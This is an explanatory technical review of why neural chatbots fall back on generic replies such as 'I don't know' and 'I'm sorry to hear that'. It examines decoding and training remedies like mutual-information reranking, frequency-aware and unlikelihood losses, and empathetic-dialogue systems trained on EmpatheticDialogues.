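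A modest error of this kind can change which reply the search returns. Suppose one person in 100 answers "How old are you?" with "I don't know", and the other 99 are spread evenly over 50 ages, at just under 2 percent each. With a perfect network, picking the most probable reply gives an age. Suppose also that "I don't know" makes up 5 percent of replies to all messages, while any particular age is negligible. A network that gives equal weight to this question and to conversation in general will put "I don't know" at 3 percent and each age at about 1 percent. Picking the most probable reply will then produce "I don't know" every time, while sampling would produce it three times in 100 instead of once, a change few users would notice.

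In *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, Jiang and de Rijke (2018) review several explanations that concern the network itself. One is that too little information from the message reaches the part that writes the reply, which would make replies generic. They also propose their own explanation, over-confidence. In their examples, the probability of the top token kept climbing as the reply went on, which they call a snowball effect. But rising confidence is not necessarily an error, because "know" is a likely word after "I don't". To show over-confidence, one would have to compare the network's probabilities with how often people continue the same way.

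Ott and colleagues did find that the network spread its probability over too many different sentences. Two human translations of the same sentence into French had an average BLEU overlap of 44.5, while two samples from the network averaged only 28.6. This spread lowers the probability of each good translation, which they suggest may help copies of the source sentence outscore it. It would presumably help a stock reply in conversation in the same way.

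Khayrallah and Sedoc tested whether "I don't know" got a higher score per token than the human reply in networks trained on DailyDialog, about 80,000 turns of practice conversation for learners of English. With their initial settings, it scored higher for 71.5 percent of the training prompts, even though the network had trained on the human replies. Filtering out replies that suit many different prompts, as *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* proposed, lowered this only to 62.1 percent. A wide search over the vocabulary size, the learning rate and the settings that discourage memorisation lowered it to 4.7 percent without filtering.

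On prompts the network hadn't seen, tuning lowered the figure only from 87.8 to 64.3 percent, so much of the gain on the training prompts may be memorisation. The tuned network was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to make memorising harder, while the initial network used it at a rate of 0.4. The remaining 64.3 percent doesn't prove a poor fit. In the example of the 1,000 people, the network is perfect, yet "I don't know" is more probable than the person's actual reply in 900 cases. A good network would therefore be expected to give a human reply a lower probability than its own output, which *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* takes as a sign of a suboptimal network.

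Crowdworkers rated the tuned network's replies only slightly higher on average than the untuned network's, with 2.7 versus 2.6 out of 5 for interest and 3.8 versus 3.5 for coherence. In side-by-side comparisons, they chose the tuned network 36.5 percent of the time and the untuned one 36.3 percent, and called the rest ties.

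## Training and decoding methods that favour varied replies

When a chatbot always searches for the most probable reply, an occasional "I don't know" can become a constant one. Li and colleagues therefore kept their trained network but changed how the program scored replies, favouring those that were more probable after the particular message than after messages in general. Later researchers also changed the training. Some gave common words less weight or penalised overused ones, and others rewarded a chatbot when a second network could predict the message from its reply.

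### One score in two forms

Li and colleagues' score is the pointwise mutual information of a message S and a reply T, with a weight, λ, on the second term:

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

When λ is 0, this is the ordinary search for the most probable reply. When λ is 1, replies are ranked by pointwise mutual information, so a very improbable reply can score highest if the message makes it much more probable than usual. Values in between balance how probable a reply is given the message against how much the message raises its probability.

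Bayes' rule gives another way to write the same score:

log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T)

Substituting the right-hand side for log p(T) turns the score into

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) − λ log p(S)

All the candidates answer the same message, so the last term is the same for each of them and can't change their order. Dropping it leaves

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

With exact probabilities, both forms rank replies identically, but in practice each needs a different extra network, and these networks make different errors. The form with p(T) uses a language model, which estimates the probability of a reply without using the message. The form with p(S|T) uses a reverse network, trained on the same conversations with messages and replies swapped. Because Li and colleagues applied the score only at decoding, they could adjust λ without retraining the networks.

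### An apology against a question

In an invented example, someone writes that they have failed their driving test for the third time. The chatbot has three candidate replies, and the last three columns give their scores at different values of λ.

| Candidate | Log-probability after this message | Log-probability over all messages | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry to hear that. | −3.0 | −3.2 | −3.0 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
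| Was it the parallel parking again? | −6.0 | −11 | −6.0 | −0.5 | 1.7 |
| Parking the fail was licence. | −14 | −24 | −14 | −2.0 | 2.8 |

The apology is about 20 times as probable as the question, so an ordinary search picks it. But the message hardly affects the apology's probability, which is 5 percent here and 4 percent in general, while it makes the question about 150 times as probable as usual. At λ = 0.5 the question wins. The order changes where

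−3.0 + 3.2λ = −6.0 + 11λ

which gives a λ of about 0.38.

The reverse form gives the same ranking. If the message has a log-probability of −12, then log p(S|T) is −11.8 for the apology and −7 for the question. At λ = 0.5 the scores are −7.4 and −6.5, so the question again scores 0.9 higher.

When λ is above about 0.62, the garbled sentence scores higher than both other replies. Its words relate to driving tests, so the message makes it much more probable, and its log probability over all messages is so low that subtracting it raises the score a lot.

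### Keeping the replies grammatical

A language model gives low probabilities to both unusual and broken sentences, so subtracting log p(T) raises the scores of both. Li and colleagues expected that keeping the term's weight, λ, below 1 would prevent nonsensical replies from being selected. If such a reply is unrelated to the message, its probability is the same with or without the message, so its score is (1 − λ) log p(T), which is still very negative. In practice, the network sometimes gave nonsense too high a probability after a particular message, and the search tended to select those replies.

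Their remedy was to subtract the language model's log-probability for only the first few words of the reply. They penalised the opening words because these largely determine the rest of the sentence, so a penalty there increases variety the most. They left later words alone because the network relies less on the message and more on the words it has already written as a reply gets longer, and the ungrammatical stretches tended to appear there. A penalty that faded gradually worked no better than a sharp cut-off. With the cut-off, the program can still build a reply one word at a time, because it can calculate the penalty for each word as it adds it.

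The reverse form can't work that way because the reverse network needs a complete reply before it can calculate how probable the message is, and there are far too many possible replies to complete them all. Li and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary beam search of width 200, kept the finished candidates, and reranked them with the full score plus a bonus for length. The candidates come from a search for probable text, so they are mostly grammatical. Reranking can only choose among them, so the list has to be long and varied. A beam width of 20 still produced 173 candidates on average and lowered BLEU only slightly.

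### What reranking achieved

On Twitter, reranking raised BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22 and distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270. The last column of the table gives the judges' preference for reranking over each of the other systems.

| System | BLEU | distinct-2 | Preference for reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, beam search | 4.31 | 0.107 | 0.11 |
| Likelihood, greedy decoding | 4.51 | 0.148 | 0.08 |
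| Language-model form | 4.86 | 0.175 | not compared |
| Reranking with the reverse form | 5.22 | 0.270 | – |
| Statistical translation | 3.60 | 0.351 | 0.29 |
| Statistical translation, neural reranking | 4.44 | 0.358 | 0.28 |

Two choices probably raised the BLEU score. Li and colleagues set λ and the length bonus to maximise BLEU on a separate set of conversations, and BLEU penalises output that is too short, so some of the gain may come from longer replies. They also note that the test conversations were selected partly for how interesting the human replies were, so dull output was likely to score badly. This is a reasonable test of whether a system can be interesting where people were, but it is less informative about messages such as "How are you doing?", which both systems answered with "I'm good".

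The human comparison covered 1,000 messages, with five judges for each pair of replies. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, a gain of 0.11 means 11 more wins than losses in every hundred comparisons. However, Li and colleagues had told the judges to prefer replies that were more specific to the message, which is nearly the same quality the score is meant to maximise. The result shows that people recognise the replies favoured by the networks' estimate of mutual information as more specific, but not that they would rather receive them. A table of random quotations would have failed this test of specificity. Judges without the instruction might have minded an odd but specific answer more than a dull one.

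The gain was modest even though the instruction favoured reranking, perhaps partly because the systems sometimes gave identical replies, which counted as ties. Variety alone didn't impress the judges, who rated the statistical translation systems well below reranking although those systems' replies had the most varied wording. Li and colleagues also had judges rate the overall quality of the reranked replies without the instruction, and the average was 3.84 out of 5. They collected no such ratings for the baseline.

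On film subtitles, the language-model form did better than reranking. It raised BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74 and distinct-2 from 0.014 to 0.066, while reranking reached 1.44 and 0.030. Li and colleagues attribute this to uniformly dull candidate lists for subtitles, which left reranking little to choose from. For "How old are you?", where the top reply had been "I don't know", the first three candidates were now "Twenty-eight", "Twenty-four" and "Long", the last of which does not answer the question.

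Other groups had mixed results with the same methods. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on Reddit, judges preferred reranking to the plain network 51.0 percent of the time for informativeness and 51.8 percent for relevance. Jiang and colleagues found that reranking lowered distinct-2 on Twitter from 0.177 to 0.152. They blame the reverse network, which had to predict two turns by different speakers from a single reply. But reranking worked for Li and colleagues, who had also joined two turns to form each input. The more important difference may be the amount of training data, since Li and colleagues had 23 million examples and Jiang and colleagues had 904,000. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, tried the language-model form on Ubuntu chat logs and found no settings that beat the baseline.

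### Making common words count for less

Jiang and colleagues wanted a single network to produce varied replies with greedy decoding, without a long candidate list or a reverse network. Their frequency-aware loss changes how much each word counts during training. They compared several versions of the loss and chose one.

They first train a network by likelihood in the usual way, then count how often each token appears in the replies it writes. The relative frequency of token i, RF(i), is its count divided by the count of all tokens. Each token then gets a weight:

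w(i) = 1 − RF(i) / (the highest RF of any token)

After rescaling the weights so that they average 1, they continue training with the loss for each correct token multiplied by its weight:

loss = −w(i) × log p(token i | message, earlier tokens)

In one set of the plain network's replies, the most common token made up 11 percent of all tokens, "i" 10 percent and "'m" 5 percent. These shares give weights of 0 for the most common token, 0.09 for "i", 0.55 for "'m" and almost 1 for a rare word. Rescaling barely changes the weights, because most of the 25,000 tokens in the vocabulary are rare and already have weights close to 1.

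The ordinary loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match people's. The reweighted loss is lowest when each probability is proportional to the human probability times the token's weight. Suppose that people begin 14 percent of replies with "i", that its weight is 0.09, and that the other opening words have an average weight of 0.9. The best probability for "i" is then

(0.14 × 0.09) / (0.14 × 0.09 + 0.86 × 0.9)

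or about 1.6 percent. So the new loss doesn't simply correct a mistake that likelihood training made. It deliberately teaches the network to use common words less than people do, which can offset greedy decoding's tendency to use them more.

On film subtitles, distinct-2 rose from 0.086 to 0.205 and BLEU from 7.34 to 8.03. The same network reached a distinct-2 of 0.142 after extra training without the weights, in smaller batches, so nearly half of the gain came from the extra training. On Twitter, the extra training had no such effect, and the frequency-aware loss raised distinct-2 from 0.177 to 0.242 while BLEU fell from 8.77 to 8.33.

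Judges of 1,000 Twitter examples preferred the new network's replies 38.6 percent of the time and the plain network's 21.5 percent of the time. Jiang and colleagues asked the judges to consider relevance, interest and grammar, so this is better evidence of a general preference than a test that told judges to favour specific replies. Some of the new network's replies were still odd. When asked about a television series, it answered "no i do n't think so i 'm watching it now", while the plain network answered "i do n't know what to say".

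The method's main drawback is instability. Jiang and colleagues report that the loss is harder to train with than the ordinary one, and that it gave no consistent improvement when they used it from the start. The most common token has a weight of zero, so a network that fully minimised the loss would never produce it, which may partly explain these problems.

### Rewarding replies that identify the message

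Zhang and colleagues objected that Li and colleagues' score only chooses among replies a network already produces, and does nothing to make the network produce better ones. Their method, adversarial information maximisation, brings mutual information into training. The exact figure is out of reach because it depends on the true probability of every message given every reply, so they use a lower bound:

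I(S;T) ≥ H(S) + (the average of log q(S|T))

Here q is a backward network's estimate of how probable the message is, given the reply. An imperfect estimate can only lower the average, so the mutual information is never less than the right-hand side. H(S) depends only on the messages, so training raises the bound by making the messages easier to guess from the replies. The chatbot writes a reply, the backward network calculates the log-probability of the message, and training makes the reply more probable if that log-probability is above average.

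Both networks learn from the chatbot's own replies, so by themselves they could in principle settle on an irrelevant but recognisable reply for each message. A third network, the discriminator, makes this harder. It learns to rate real message-reply pairs as better matched than generated ones, while the chatbot learns to narrow the difference in ratings.

On Reddit, distinct-2 rose from 0.153 for the plain network to 0.205 for the first adversarial version and 0.220 for the second, which also trained the backward network adversarially. Human replies scored 0.616. The two versions took about 2.5 and 3.5 times as much computation as the plain network. The replies could still be strange. When asked "Why would he throw a lighter at you?", the plain network replied "I don't know", and the first adversarial version replied "Though he didn't use a potato."

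Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, had already used reinforcement learning to reduce dullness. Their reward fell when a reply was likely to lead the other speaker to give one of eight listed dull responses, such as "I have no idea".

### Penalising overused words, or sampling

Unlikelihood training adds to the usual loss a second one that lowers the probability of chosen unwanted words. For an unwanted token c, the added loss is

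−log(1 − p(c | message, earlier tokens))

The unlikelihood penalty is close to zero when the token c is improbable and grows without limit as the probability of c approaches 1. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves within a text. One version cut repeated four-word sequences by 97 percent.

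Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, adapted unlikelihood training to words that a chatbot overuses across conversations. They keep a running count of the tokens in the chatbot's replies and penalise those it uses more often than people do. The penalty is larger for tokens that are common and heavily overused, and it disappears once the two frequencies match. The frequency-aware loss has no such stopping point, because its weights depend only on how common a token is, not on how often people use it.

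They compared this with nucleus sampling, which needs no further training. In their table, "frequent" words are the most common ones, which together make up 40 percent of human usage, and "rarest" words are the least common ones, which make up the last 10 percent. Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts real replies. A perplexity of 11.4 means the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 11.4 equally likely tokens. F1 measures how much the words in a generated reply overlap with those in the human reply.

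| Replies | Frequent words, % | Rarest words, % | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40.0 | 10.0 | – | – |
| Likelihood training, no sampling | 49.1 | 6.8 | 11.4 | 0.199 |
| Unlikelihood, strong | 43.0 | 7.1 | 12.5 | 0.190 |
| Unlikelihood, strongest | 39.9 | 7.3 | 14.4 | 0.174 |
| Nucleus sampling, top 50% | 42.5 | 7.2 | 11.4 | 0.160 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 39.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 0.141 |

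The strongest unlikelihood setting reduced the use of frequent words to the human level, but the network became noticeably worse at predicting real replies and the rarest words remained too rare. Lowering one token's probability also raises the probability of others, and *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the word-by-word version of the method because those other tokens can be irrelevant.

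Unrestricted sampling from the unchanged network matched human word frequencies almost exactly. This suggests that the network had learned from likelihood training how often people use common words, and that decoding caused their overuse. Ott and colleagues had found the same in translation. The evidence here comes from dialogue but covers only single words.

Li, Roller and colleagues consider the low F1 scores a serious drawback of sampling. The scores are low partly because F1, like BLEU, can underrate a good reply. But even a perfect network that samples will say "I don't know" as often as people do. Jiang and de Rijke make a related criticism of methods that feed random numbers into the network, which they say bypass the problem without improving the underlying network.

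Google's chatbot Meena, described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), limited the effect of unlucky draws by sampling several complete replies and keeping the most probable. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) instead reports good results from beam search when replies had to reach a minimum length. Judges found its best chatbot more engaging than Meena in 75 percent of comparisons, although the two also differed in size and training data. A minimum length makes replies longer, but they can still start with a stock sentence.

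### Tokens, phrases and whole replies

The frequency-aware loss and Li, Roller and colleagues' penalty measure variety by single tokens. That suits a chatbot that starts most of its replies with "i", but stock expressions of sympathy use words that good replies also need. A penalty on "sorry" and "hear" discourages "I'm sorry to hear that" and "Sorry, did you hear back from the hospital?" equally.

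Roller and colleagues noticed that their chatbots tended to repeat certain phrases, so they counted short word sequences in the replies and penalised tokens that belonged to sequences the chatbots used more often than people did. They called their first experiments with this method inconclusive.

In He and Glass's method, when the same reply makes up more than a set share of the chatbot's recent replies, training lowers the probability of that whole reply and raises that of the human reply to the same message. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, the most common reply fell from 37.4 percent of the output to 9.8 percent, about the same as in the human replies. The language-model form of Li and colleagues' score lowered it only to 23 percent. However, every penalised reply contained the marker that ends a sentence, so the network at first learned to avoid stopping and produced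 long, ungrammatical replies, and He and Glass had to reduce the penalty on that marker to a tenth. Even then, varied replies were not always relevant. To "now these are long haired", said about dogs, the network's answer changed from "i do n't know" to "i 've been in a very very good shape".

Counting identical replies also misses rewording. If a chatbot apologises in 30 percent of its replies but spreads the apologies evenly over ten wordings, each wording makes up only 3 percent of replies, and a 5 percent threshold would penalise none of them. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, arguing that earlier methods of this kind overlook generic replies that are individually rare and encourage rare replies that mean nothing. Li and colleagues (2015) had met a similar problem when an added technique for varying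 the candidate replies produced different words with the same meaning, such as "I haven't a clue" for "I don't know".

Rewording an apology adds almost nothing to its mutual information with the message, but this measure also depends on the unit being scored. The reverse form scores the whole reply, so a single specific detail can make up for a stock opening. A reverse network could easily predict the message from "I'm sorry to hear that you failed your driving test again", so the reply would score well despite its stock opening.

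## How empathy training made "I'm sorry to hear that" the default

Chatbots trained on film subtitles, Twitter or Reddit fell back on "I don't know". Those trained on EmpatheticDialogues instead tended to answer bad news with "I'm sorry to hear that" and good news with "That is great", and sometimes mixed the two up. The apology became so familiar that *Affective Decoding for Empathetic Response Generation* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used it as its example of the generic replies that empathetic systems tend to produce.

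The chatbots learned "I'm sorry to hear that" from the people in the dataset, who used it much less often. Most attempts to improve the chatbots focused on recognising the speaker's emotion, which helped them choose the right stock sentence more than it helped them avoid stock sentences.

### Two strangers and four turns

To build the dataset, Rashkin and colleagues hired 810 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker picked an emotion word and wrote one to three sentences about a time they had felt that way. Workers then paired up for two short chats, each playing the speaker once and the listener once. The speaker told their story, and the listener, who saw neither the emotion word nor the description, had to respond from the conversation alone. To keep the 32 emotions balanced, the researchers steered workers towards the words that they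 or others had chosen least. The final shares range from 1.9 percent for "faithful" to 5.1 percent for "surprised".

The 24,850 conversations in EmpatheticDialogues could last up to eight turns but averaged 4.31, with 15.2 words per turn. *A Critical Analysis of EmpatheticDialogues as a Corpus for Empathetic Engagement* (Debnath and Conlan, 2023) compares this with 7.9 turns in DailyDialog and 7.4 in Persona-Chat, where crowdworkers get to know each other while playing assigned characters. It also found that speakers wrote more than listeners, averaging 18.8 tokens per turn against 11.6.

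A typical listener therefore had two turns of about a dozen words each to respond to a stranger, under instructions to be empathetic. A friend might ask about a dead pet they remembered, but a stranger has no shared past to draw on, so a short acknowledgement is an easy and safe choice. This explanation fits the set-up, but confirming it would require a comparison with conversations between friends. One training example shows how a listener can end up giving such a reply. A speaker reports strange noises around the house at night, and the listener answers, "oh no! That's scary! What do you think it is?" The speaker doesn't know. The listener then has little left to ask and writes, "I'm sorry to hear that. I wish I could help you figure it out".

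Rashkin and colleagues list the three content words that speakers and listeners used most for each emotion. Some of them are:

| Emotion label | Speakers' commonest words | Listeners' commonest words |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | really, away, get | sorry, oh, hear |
| Devastated | got, really, sad | sorry, oh, hear |
| Furious | mad, car, someone | oh, that's, get |
| Annoyed | get, work, really | that's, oh, get |
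| Proud | got, happy, really | that's, great, good |
| Joyful | happy, got, i'm | that's, good, great |

"Sorry" is among the listeners' three most common words for only four of the 32 emotions: sad, devastated, lonely and disappointed. "Good" is among them for sixteen, and several emotions share the same three words. Even if a chatbot learned to tell joy from pride perfectly, these lists would give it little basis for answering them differently, though they leave out the rarer words that make a reply specific.

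In *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations*, Welivita and Pu (2020) labelled by hand the intent of all 521 listener sentences in 160 conversations, 20 for each of eight emotions. Questions made up 24.4 percent of the sentences and acknowledgements such as "That sounds like double good news" 22.5 percent. Only 28 sentences, or 5.4 percent, expressed sympathy, so the listeners asked questions more than four times as often as they expressed sympathy.

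A chatbot can still learn to apologise by default from these conversations, because the apology varies much less in wording than the questions do. If 30 percent of listeners ask a question, each worded differently, and 10 percent write "I'm sorry to hear that", a search for the most probable reply returns the apology every time, just as it returned "I don't know" for film dialogue. Rashkin and colleagues used a form of beam search, which approximates this search, as did several later researchers.

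### What the ratings rewarded

Rashkin and colleagues tested systems that generate replies and systems that select them from a stored collection. All were Transformers, the network design behind current language models, and were first trained on text from Reddit. Crowdworkers rated replies from 1 to 5 for relevance and for empathy, meaning whether they showed understanding of the speaker's feelings. Each system received at least 100 ratings.

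| How the system got its reply | Further training on EmpatheticDialogues | Empathy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated it | No | 2.31 | 2.21 |
| Generated it | Yes | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Selected it from Reddit | No | 2.82 | 3.03 |
| Selected it from Reddit | Yes | 2.51 | 2.90 |
| Selected it from the dataset's replies | No | 3.45 | 3.55 |
| Selected it from the dataset's replies | Yes | 3.76 | 3.76 |
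| A person wrote it | – | 4.19 | 4.55 |

Training on Reddit took two days on 32 graphics processors. The further training took an hour on one and raised the generative system's empathy rating by nearly a full point.

When the systems that selected existing sentences as replies had only Reddit to choose from, further training did not help. Their rating fell from 2.82 to 2.51, a drop small enough to be chance. Replacing the Reddit sentences with ones from EmpatheticDialogues raised the rating to 3.45 without any further training. Much of what the raters recognised as empathy was therefore already in the sentences, even though each had been written in answer to another person's story. The sentences still had to fit, and the system picked the best match from thousands of candidates.

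The researchers also tried putting an emotion word, predicted by a separate classifier, in front of each message, as in "proud I finally got promoted!" This did not help the generating system. Its empathy score fell from 3.25 to 3.16, and its perplexity rose from 21.2 to 24.3, meaning it became worse at predicting human replies. The empathy score of a selecting system based on BERT, a larger pretrained language model, rose from 3.71 to 3.93. But it rose slightly more, to 4.03, when the added word was a topic predicted by a classifier trained on old internet newsgroups, so the improvement did not depend on the word being an emotion.

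### A decoder for every emotion

Lin and colleagues drew a different lesson. They argued that the trouble lay in having one decoder, the part of the network that writes the reply, learn to respond to every emotion, since this would encourage generic replies. MoEL therefore has its 32 emotion decoders, plus one shared decoder that always contributes fully. Each decoder produces a list of numbers, V, and the program weights the emotion decoders by the estimated probability, p, of each emotion:

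V = V(shared) + sum, over all emotions, of p(emotion) × V(emotion)

A final decoder turns the combined numbers into words. Training improves the emotion estimates and raises the probability of the human reply at the same time. The early estimates are close to random and would send training examples to the wrong decoders, so the training program often uses the true emotion label instead, and does this less as training continues.

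The design helps the system choose an appropriate reaction. One speaker had really wanted a job that went to a more experienced candidate. A plain Transformer answered, "that is good. i hope you have a good time." MoEL answered, "i am sorry to hear that. i am sure you will do great again". Both replies are formulaic. MoEL's is clearly better because it fits bad news, but it would suit a lost tennis match equally well.

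Majumder and colleagues wrote that MoEL "often resorts to generic and repetitive, although empathetic, responses". When a speaker was upset about losing a favourite hoodie, MoEL gave the same apology three times in a row, whereas the human listener asked, "did you retrace your steps".

The MIME system is based on the idea that an empathetic listener partly mirrors the speaker's emotion. Such a listener responds to good news mostly with happiness, and to bad news with shared distress and some hope. MIME first classifies the speaker's emotion as positive or negative. It then draws a random mixture of positive emotions and another of negative ones, with odds that depend on the conversation, and processes the conversation once with each mixture. A gate, a small trainable component, controls how much of the mirroring version and the opposite version reaches the decoder. The random draws are meant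 to make replies more varied.

Majumder and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. Judges rated the replies 3.14 for empathy with neither part, 3.67 with emotions sorted into good and bad, and 3.87 with mirroring as well. The replies' relevance to what the speaker had said hardly changed, with ratings of 3.58, 3.63 and 3.60.

MIME was also slightly less accurate than MoEL at identifying the exact emotion (34 percent against 38), but judges rated its replies higher for empathy (3.87 against 3.71) and relevance (3.60 against 3.32). Apparently, a system can reply acceptably when it identifies the emotion only roughly, as long as it doesn't confuse good news with bad.

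### Adding what the speaker wants

Sabour and colleagues thought that earlier systems paid too much attention to the emotion and too little to the situation. Their system, CEM, consults COMET, a language model trained to make everyday inferences about events. For the speaker's last message, COMET supplies five guesses of each of five kinds:

- how the person feels about the event
- what they intended
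- what they needed beforehand
- what they want next
- what effect the event has on them

Sabour and colleagues left out a sixth kind, which infers the person's character, because they considered judging the speaker no part of empathy.

CEM encodes inferences about feelings separately from the other four kinds and attaches both sets to every word of the conversation. It predicts the emotion label from the version that includes the inferences about feelings. A gate then sets how much each kind of inference contributes to the reply.

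The example of the parent looking at old photographs shows what COMET's guesses can add. The speaker had called the feeling "bittersweet", and the label was "sentimental". MoEL apologised twice, EmpDG produced "I am so happy for you", and MIME produced "That is so sweet. I am sure you miss them." COMET's guesses included the feelings "nostalgic, happy, sad" and the purpose "to reminisce memories". CEM replied that it is always nice to have those memories, which is the only one of the four replies to mention memories, though it doesn't acknowledge the sadness in "bittersweet".

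In another example, the speaker had decided to get a puppy and "put the word out". All the systems recognised that this was good news, but MoEL replied, "That is good, I am glad you did not get a dog." MIME and EmpDG told the speaker how proud they must be, perhaps because people also say "I was ready" before an exam. CEM asked, "Did you get a good dog?" The other three systems lacked an understanding of the event, which no emotion label could have supplied. CEM's understanding was also incomplete, since the speaker was still looking for a dog.

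### The diagnosis and the remedy

Better inferences did not eliminate the stock phrases. In early experiments, Sabour and colleagues noticed that models trained on EmpatheticDialogues kept producing similar replies, such as an apology for bad news and "That is good to hear" for good news. Like Li and colleagues in 2015, they blamed the models for giving too much probability to replies containing very common phrases. So they added Jiang and colleagues' frequency-aware loss, which makes common words count for less in training.

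Jiang and colleagues had trained with that loss alone, after a first round of ordinary training. Sabour and colleagues used it alongside the ordinary loss from the start and multiplied it by 1.5. If w is a word's weight in the frequency-aware loss, its total weight in training becomes

1 + 1.5 × w

The most common token has a w of 0 and a rare one has a w of about 1, so a rare word counts roughly two and a half times as much as the most common one. This is much gentler than the original method, which didn't count the most common token at all. The penalty falls mainly on words such as "i" and "that". "Sorry" is presumably far less common than either, so the loss affects the apology mostly through the ordinary words around "sorry".

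Sabour and colleagues then trained versions of CEM that each lacked one part and compared them with the earlier systems, which they had retrained. Distinct-2 appears here as a percentage.

| System | Emotion accuracy, % | distinct-2, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | – | 2.02 | 37.62 |
| Transformer that also predicts the emotion | 33.57 | 1.67 | 37.75 |
| MoEL | 30.62 | 2.10 | 36.93 |
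| MIME | 31.36 | 1.90 | 37.09 |
| CEM | 39.11 | 2.99 | 36.11 |
| CEM without inferred feelings | 33.76 | 2.52 | 36.49 |
| CEM without the other inferences | 36.42 | 2.47 | 36.63 |
| CEM without the frequency-aware loss | 38.82 | 1.96 | 35.60 |

Without the frequency-aware loss, CEM's distinct-2 falls from 2.99 to 1.96, slightly below that of the plain Transformer, which has no inferences or emotion classifier. On their own, then, these additions did not make CEM's wording more varied. The inferences seem to help when the loss is present, since removing either group of them lowers distinct-2 by about half a point. They may supply specific content for the reply, while the loss keeps common words from displacing it.

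Perplexity rose only slightly, from 35.60 to 36.11, or about 0.02 bits per token. Some rise is expected, because the extra loss is designed to pull the network's probabilities away from the human ones.

Human judges preferred CEM's replies to MoEL's for how much they conveyed about the context, by 61.0 to 30.6 percent. The margin over MIME was only 48.6 to 45.0 percent, which could be chance. Sabour and colleagues suspect that judges gave MIME credit for length, since its replies averaged 12.8 words and CEM's averaged 9.6. These comparisons used the complete CEM, so they can't separate the effect of the inferences from the effect of the loss.

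### A table to set aside

Sabour and colleagues supported their diagnosis with a table of common three-word phrases. According to the table, "sorry to hear" appears in at least 50 percent of replies, and "to hear that" and "oh no that" each appear in at least 67 percent. Their text describes these as phrases that the models repeat, but the table's caption describes them as the most common phrases in the training set, which people wrote.

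The figure of 50 percent can't be right for human replies. Welivita and Pu found 28 sympathetic sentences in 160 conversations. Their statistics for the whole dataset show an average of just over two listener turns per conversation, so those 160 contain about 330 replies. Even if all 28 sentences were in separate replies and included "sorry to hear", the phrase would appear in only 8 or 9 percent of replies. This is not a direct count of the phrase, and the sample covers only eight of the dataset's 32 emotions. But "sorry" is among the listeners' top three words for one of those eight, sadness, and for four of the full 32, which is the same proportion. The sample would have to be very unrepresentative for the true figure to be 50 percent.

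The reported shares are hard to believe. The table also gives "wow that is" a share of at least 50 percent. If "oh no that" appears in at least 67 percent of replies, at least 17 percent of replies must contain both phrases, expressing dismay and delight together. None of the published examples does this. The figures would make more sense if each applied to a group of three phrases, but the caption applies the 50 percent to "sorry to hear" alone. Sabour and colleagues' diagnosis may well be correct, but it needs other evidence, such as their own experiment with the loss removed.

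### Better recognition, same phrases

Many of these systems rest on the assumption that a chatbot that recognises emotion better will give more fitting and specific replies. Sabour and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this. Distinct-2 measures variety rather than specificity, but a chatbot with few phrases can't give specific replies to thousands of different people.

Training the plain Transformer to predict the emotion lowered its distinct-2 from 2.02 to 1.67. Among the earlier systems in the table, the one that predicted emotion most accurately had the least varied replies, and the least accurate, MoEL, had the most varied. In the cleanest comparison, which changes only the loss, CEM's emotion accuracy stays at about 39 percent while its distinct-2 drops by a third, so a model can evidently be that accurate and still use very repetitive wording.

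Zeng and colleagues tested several ways of using the emotion with a network already trained on a large collection of books. Two raters scored 100 replies per system from 0 to 3.

| Use of the emotion | Empathy | Relevance | distinct-2, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 2.04 | 7.0 |
| Emotion word put before the conversation | 1.94 | 2.04 | 7.9 |
| Predicting the emotion as a second training task | 1.85 | 1.92 | 6.7 |
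| Emotion supplied at every word of the reply | 2.18 | 2.23 | 7.2 |
| MoEL, for comparison | 1.63 | 1.53 | 2.3 |

The second training task lowered both ratings a little, although in direct comparisons the raters were almost evenly split between that system and the one that ignored the emotion. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the two tasks compete. Supplying the emotion at every word did raise the ratings, so information about the emotion can help if the network uses it well. None of these changes had much effect on variety, but the networks pretrained on books had a distinct-2 about three times as high as MoEL's.

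The small size of EmpatheticDialogues may explain that difference. It has about 51,000 listener turns, far fewer than the 23 million examples that Li and colleagues had from Twitter. Those 51,000 turns may be enough to teach a network how people acknowledge sadness, but not what people ask about puppies or skateboards. The pretrained networks also had about five times as many parameters as MoEL, which may account for part of the gap. The pretrained networks still used the formula, however. When Zeng and colleagues had their best system write both sides of a conversation about a mother with cancer, both of the listener's turns contained "i 'm sorry to hear that".

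Results from later systems are consistent with the assumption but don't establish it. Qi (2026), in *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation*, collects published scores for eleven of these systems, and the two with the highest emotion accuracy, at 52 and 56 percent, also have the highest distinct-2, at 5.2 and 7.0. But according to Qi, these two systems also read the speaker's written description of the situation, which the human listeners never saw. This extra information could raise both scores without either causing the other.

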